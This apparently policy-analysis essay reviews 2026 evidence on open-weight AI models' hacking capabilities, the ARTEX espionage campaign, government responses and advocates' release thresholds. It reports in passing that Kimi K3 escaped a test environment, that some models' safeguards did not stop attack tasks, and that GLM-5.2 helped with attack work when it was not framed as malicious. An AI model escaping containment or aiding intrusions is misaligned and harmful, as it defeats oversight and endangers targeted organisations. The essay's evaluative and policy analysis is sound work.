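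Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than CAISI had reported two weeks earlier. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

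From that one success, the two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They added that the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. According to Ding and Anderson, Kimi K3 also got out of one of the British institute's test environments, though it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

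Whether Kimi K3 had a dangerous capability depends on the threshold, which needed to be defined before the test. Kimi K3 crossed the threshold if completing a simulated network attack once is enough, but not if it had to take control of a target through Chrome, where it scored zero out of 41. Its marginal risk is also debatable. Four publicly available closed models had completed the same network attack, two of them in six or seven of their ten attempts, but the testers had switched off the models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do.

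The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by SaferAI, the nonprofit whose chief executive had accepted open models up to about the first Llama. SaferAI estimated that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers could not finish the hacking part. That difference would matter more to a would-be attacker than a few months of capability.

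### Attacks that used DeepSeek

On 17 October 2026, an espionage group linked to China began using ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and lets it plan an intrusion. Over the next 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to the security company CrowdStrike. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American makers of weapons and chips. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) says that ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek and partly on a commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator chose the targets and gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

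CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine of the organisations. It told one outlet that about 140 had been compromised, but according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), that figure includes cases in which the company had only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that a human hacker types up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could issue more than 1,500.

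This is the clearest case so far of serious misuse involving a developer that publishes its weights, but it is weaker evidence about the publishing itself. The methods were mostly familiar. To get into a Greek government body, for instance, the operator gave the program authentication keys from a 2022 file, which nobody seems to have changed since. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* notes that ARTEX can also run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the tool's documentation. If the attackers ran their own copy of DeepSeek, nobody could have cut them off. If they rented it as a service, the company could have done so, and keeping the weights private would not in itself have stopped them.

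In August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 said Chinese hackers liked DeepSeek because it offered decent performance at a low price with very few barriers, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The hackers also wanted Western models but found their safeguards harder to get around, although one group had used Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems. TeamT5 had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3 and thought it cost too much for hackers to run.

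Attackers did not choose the strongest open model. In the British tests, the newest large DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, did worse on the simulated network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized closed model seven months older. But a full-length attempt with V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6. A spy with 200 targets can afford many failures at that price. An advocate whose threshold covers only what a model can do in a single attempt would overlook this, and might object to Kimi K3 while accepting the models that hackers use.

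A more direct demonstration of what an open model can do came on 29 October, when Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before it reaches people's computers, and anyone who reads it can work out what was broken. GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would have needed to click only once. Mozilla could remove much of this danger by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, a defensive adaptation that does not depend on controlling any model.

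### Defenders use them too

After a commercial model would not help with the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to an open model, which The Indian Express identified as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 would help with technical work on attacks as long as nobody described the work as malicious, so Hugging Face benefited from the same feature that worried CAISI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

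Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought this was overstated. He told TechCrunch that hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. He is surely right about hospitals, but an organisation with skilled engineers, such as Hugging Face, may gain a good deal from a model it can run immediately and without permission. The episode is also weaker evidence for open weights than it first appears, because the commercial model was presumably capable of the work. If its maker had given trusted defenders a version that did not refuse, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2, but during the emergency it would have depended on that company's opinion of who counts as a trusted defender.

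Z.ai tried to give defenders a head start with its next model, GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report that before publishing the weights in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. These measures resemble the disclosure and adaptation steps of the camelidAI protocol. Epoch's Firefox result suggests that adaptation was incomplete when Z.ai released the weights, which it could do without anyone else certifying that adaptation was complete.

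### Has everyone heard this before?

Nathan Lambert objected to the alarm over open weights after Anthropic announced Mythos. According to an unsigned summary of his argument on 4o4-ai, he saw the alarm as a repeat of earlier cycles. People called open models dangerous when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and again when GPT-4 came out in 2023, and the alarm faded both times. He admitted that the latest case was "more nuanced", because hacking is a more concrete threat than disinformation.

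Two false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence the third time, but they are weak evidence that the third alarm is also false, because the models in question can do things that GPT-2 could not. Lambert seems to accept this, since he bases most of his argument on two mistakes he thinks his opponents make.

One approach is to treat the gap between open and closed models as fixed. Lambert expects open models to fall further behind overall, but for hacking he thinks what matters is how quickly they can learn that specific skill, which a developer can probably teach from public code. Measurements from 2026 do not so far support his prediction about the overall gap. Epoch put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a small change for such a rough estimate. His view on hacking has held up better, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the closed frontier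 in hacking than in general ability.

The other mistake is to assume that anyone with the weights has the capability. Lambert supposed that Mythos had about 8 trillion parameters, and estimated that running a model that large would take on the order of 100 high-end chips and $10,000 a day. A user would also need software around the model, as programmers who use Claude do. TeamT5's explanation of why hackers avoid Kimi K3 fits the cost argument well. The software argument is weaker now, because ARTEX's developer gave the necessary software away. He withdrew it in October when he saw how people were using it, but copies are still circulating.

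The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes a bolder claim, that fear of open models is ceding ground to China. It puts GLM-5.2 within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. CAISI found a much larger gap on a private programming test, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. Developers cannot train on a test they have never seen, so CAISI's comparison is probably the better guide. The larger gap helps the critics of alarm, because a weaker model is less dangerous, but it also means we can infer less from today's open models about what the next ones will do.

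Lambert thought hacking might eventually cross a moral threshold that would make open release unacceptable, as he believes image generators already have by making fake sexual pictures of real people. He asked researchers to find out how open and closed models compare at hacking, how vulnerable important infrastructure is, and how much of it organisations with early access could repair before a model's release. Amodei's request for tests covers the first question but has little to do with the other two.

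### What Washington and Beijing did

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to either of two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for all customers. Within days, Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone in the world to download.

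A later White House framework, under which developers voluntarily submit certain closed frontier models for a cyber risk review, reportedly leaves out open models for now. CAISI still tests Chinese open models, but their developers do not have to wait for the results or act on them. CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after the model's release. CAISI and its British counterpart published their first findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights as planned, and updated the findings in August.

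This was close to a trial of Amodei's proposal. Two governments tested a strong open model for cyber risks before its weights were released, but the test made no visible difference because nobody had decided beforehand what result should stop the release.

China's government was moving towards restrictions at the same time. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Reuters reported in early July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, perhaps by forbidding public release. Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai in which he urged his audience to encourage open source and called for early warning and emergency response systems. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging three-tier approach in which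 developers would release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive models inside China.

The ministry then published the draft export rules on 16 October, the day before the ARTEX campaign began, so they were not a response to those attacks. In a CNAS commentary that month, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, Vivek Chilukuri interpreted the rules as a possible shift away from China's long embrace of open-weight models.

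Chinese developers began restricting their releases before the rules were final. In November, Ding and Anderson reported that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without releasing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' abilities in hacking, and soon in biology, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

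An open-weight advocate who spent the summer fighting an American ban would worry more about Alibaba's decision than about anything Amodei wrote. People who endorse open models conditionally want a useful model without a particular dangerous ability, and Tencent's approach is closer to that. Whether the ability stays out depends on how the developer removed it. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, says that leaving hazardous material out of the training data made models about ten times harder to retrain for harmful uses in biology. A few dozen to a couple of hundred steps of further training usually undo protections added to a finished model. Hacking may also be harder to leave out than virology, because it overlaps with ordinary programming, which customers want.

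### What the advocates did

The advocates who named numbers in advance are the easiest to check. By January 2024, the Center for AI Policy wanted to forbid the release of models trained with more than 3×10²⁴ operations. In Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8×10²⁴, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 4.9×10²⁴ and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2×10²⁴, so the Center's rule would have stopped all three. ControlAI's proposed licence at 10²⁵ operations would have exempted them, even though they score well above GPT-4, which took about 2.1×10²⁵ and would have been covered. Both limits gave a definite answer, but a limit on computing power tends, as it ages, to exempt models stronger than some it covers.

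SaferAI's position appears to have changed. If it still put the limit at the first Llama, it could have objected to GLM-5.2 without testing it. Instead, it ran an evaluation, and Papadatos said that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". This condition concerns risk, so it could in principle allow a much stronger model. But his remark is brief and a colleague gave the earlier limit, so this may reflect a difference between the two more than a considered change of policy.

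Casper, who works on safeguards for open models, said in November 2025 that it was hard to overstate how beneficial open models were for spreading power and enabling safety research. He also said that anyone could find about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately retrained to lack safeguards. He predicted that 2026 would be a big year for open models and their risks, and asked for better ways to manage them. He was right about the year, but because he had not asked for a limit, no event in it could have shown whether he would keep to one.

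The events of 2026 also cannot show whether Amodei kept his word, because his statement fits either a strong or a weak result from Kimi K3. If the model had matched Mythos at hacking, he could have said that it had a dangerous capability and that his endorsement never covered it. If it had failed every task, he could have called it a public good. Anthropic published his July statement four days after the joint assessment of Kimi K3 became public, but he did not say whether the model met his condition. He did keep his narrower promise not to ask for a ban, while officials were considering one.

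Alexander predicts in Astral Codex Ten that governments will ban open weights after hacking causes some number of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast could prove wrong, but it has not had a proper test yet. The ARTEX campaign was espionage, and the published accounts describe stolen access and compromised mailboxes but do not report losses near that scale. The campaign also shows a difficulty with his plan, because several more events like it could happen before anyone agrees that the first serious harm has arrived. It was large enough to alarm people who follow the subject, and it involved a developer of open models, but it was not the sort of disaster that makes a government panic.

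Greenblatt had made a stronger commitment than the others. In August 2025, two months after his post, he applied his view to gpt-oss-120b. He estimated that its release would lead to about 2,000 bioterrorism deaths in expectation, but thought it would probably save more lives in the longer run. He thought there was perhaps a 25% chance that the model really belonged at OpenAI's High level in biology.

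Open models have probably surpassed Claude Opus 4, the model that prompted his post, in general ability. Claude Opus 4 scores 143.4 on Epoch's index, and one of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, released two months later, scores 145.8. If open models' knowledge of biology has kept pace, which nobody has shown, the releases he was willing to tolerate have been going on for more than a year. The absence of a pandemic is almost no evidence about whether he was right, because at the risk he estimated, most years would pass without one anyway.

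One of his conditions for opposing a release was that the model could speed up AI research significantly. The official evaluations did not measure this. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, so an indirect test could be whether GPT-5.2 helped researchers that much when it was new. But the answer would come from its developer's staff and would be hard to check.

Another condition was that a model could copy itself to new computers and keep running there. Kimi K3 showed part of that ability in its one complete attack on the simulated network, but few of the companies it might break into would have the hardware to run a model that large. Smaller open models could run in more places, but they are worse at breaking in. The public evidence therefore does not show that either condition has been met, and there is very little evidence on AI research.

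Greenblatt also expected developers to test whether their models could help with biological weapons and make a serious effort to reduce that risk. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, reported no results of its own on hacking or safeguards, and did not answer TechCrunch's questions. Under his 2025 standard, Greenblatt could call these omissions unacceptable without asking Z.ai to withhold the model.
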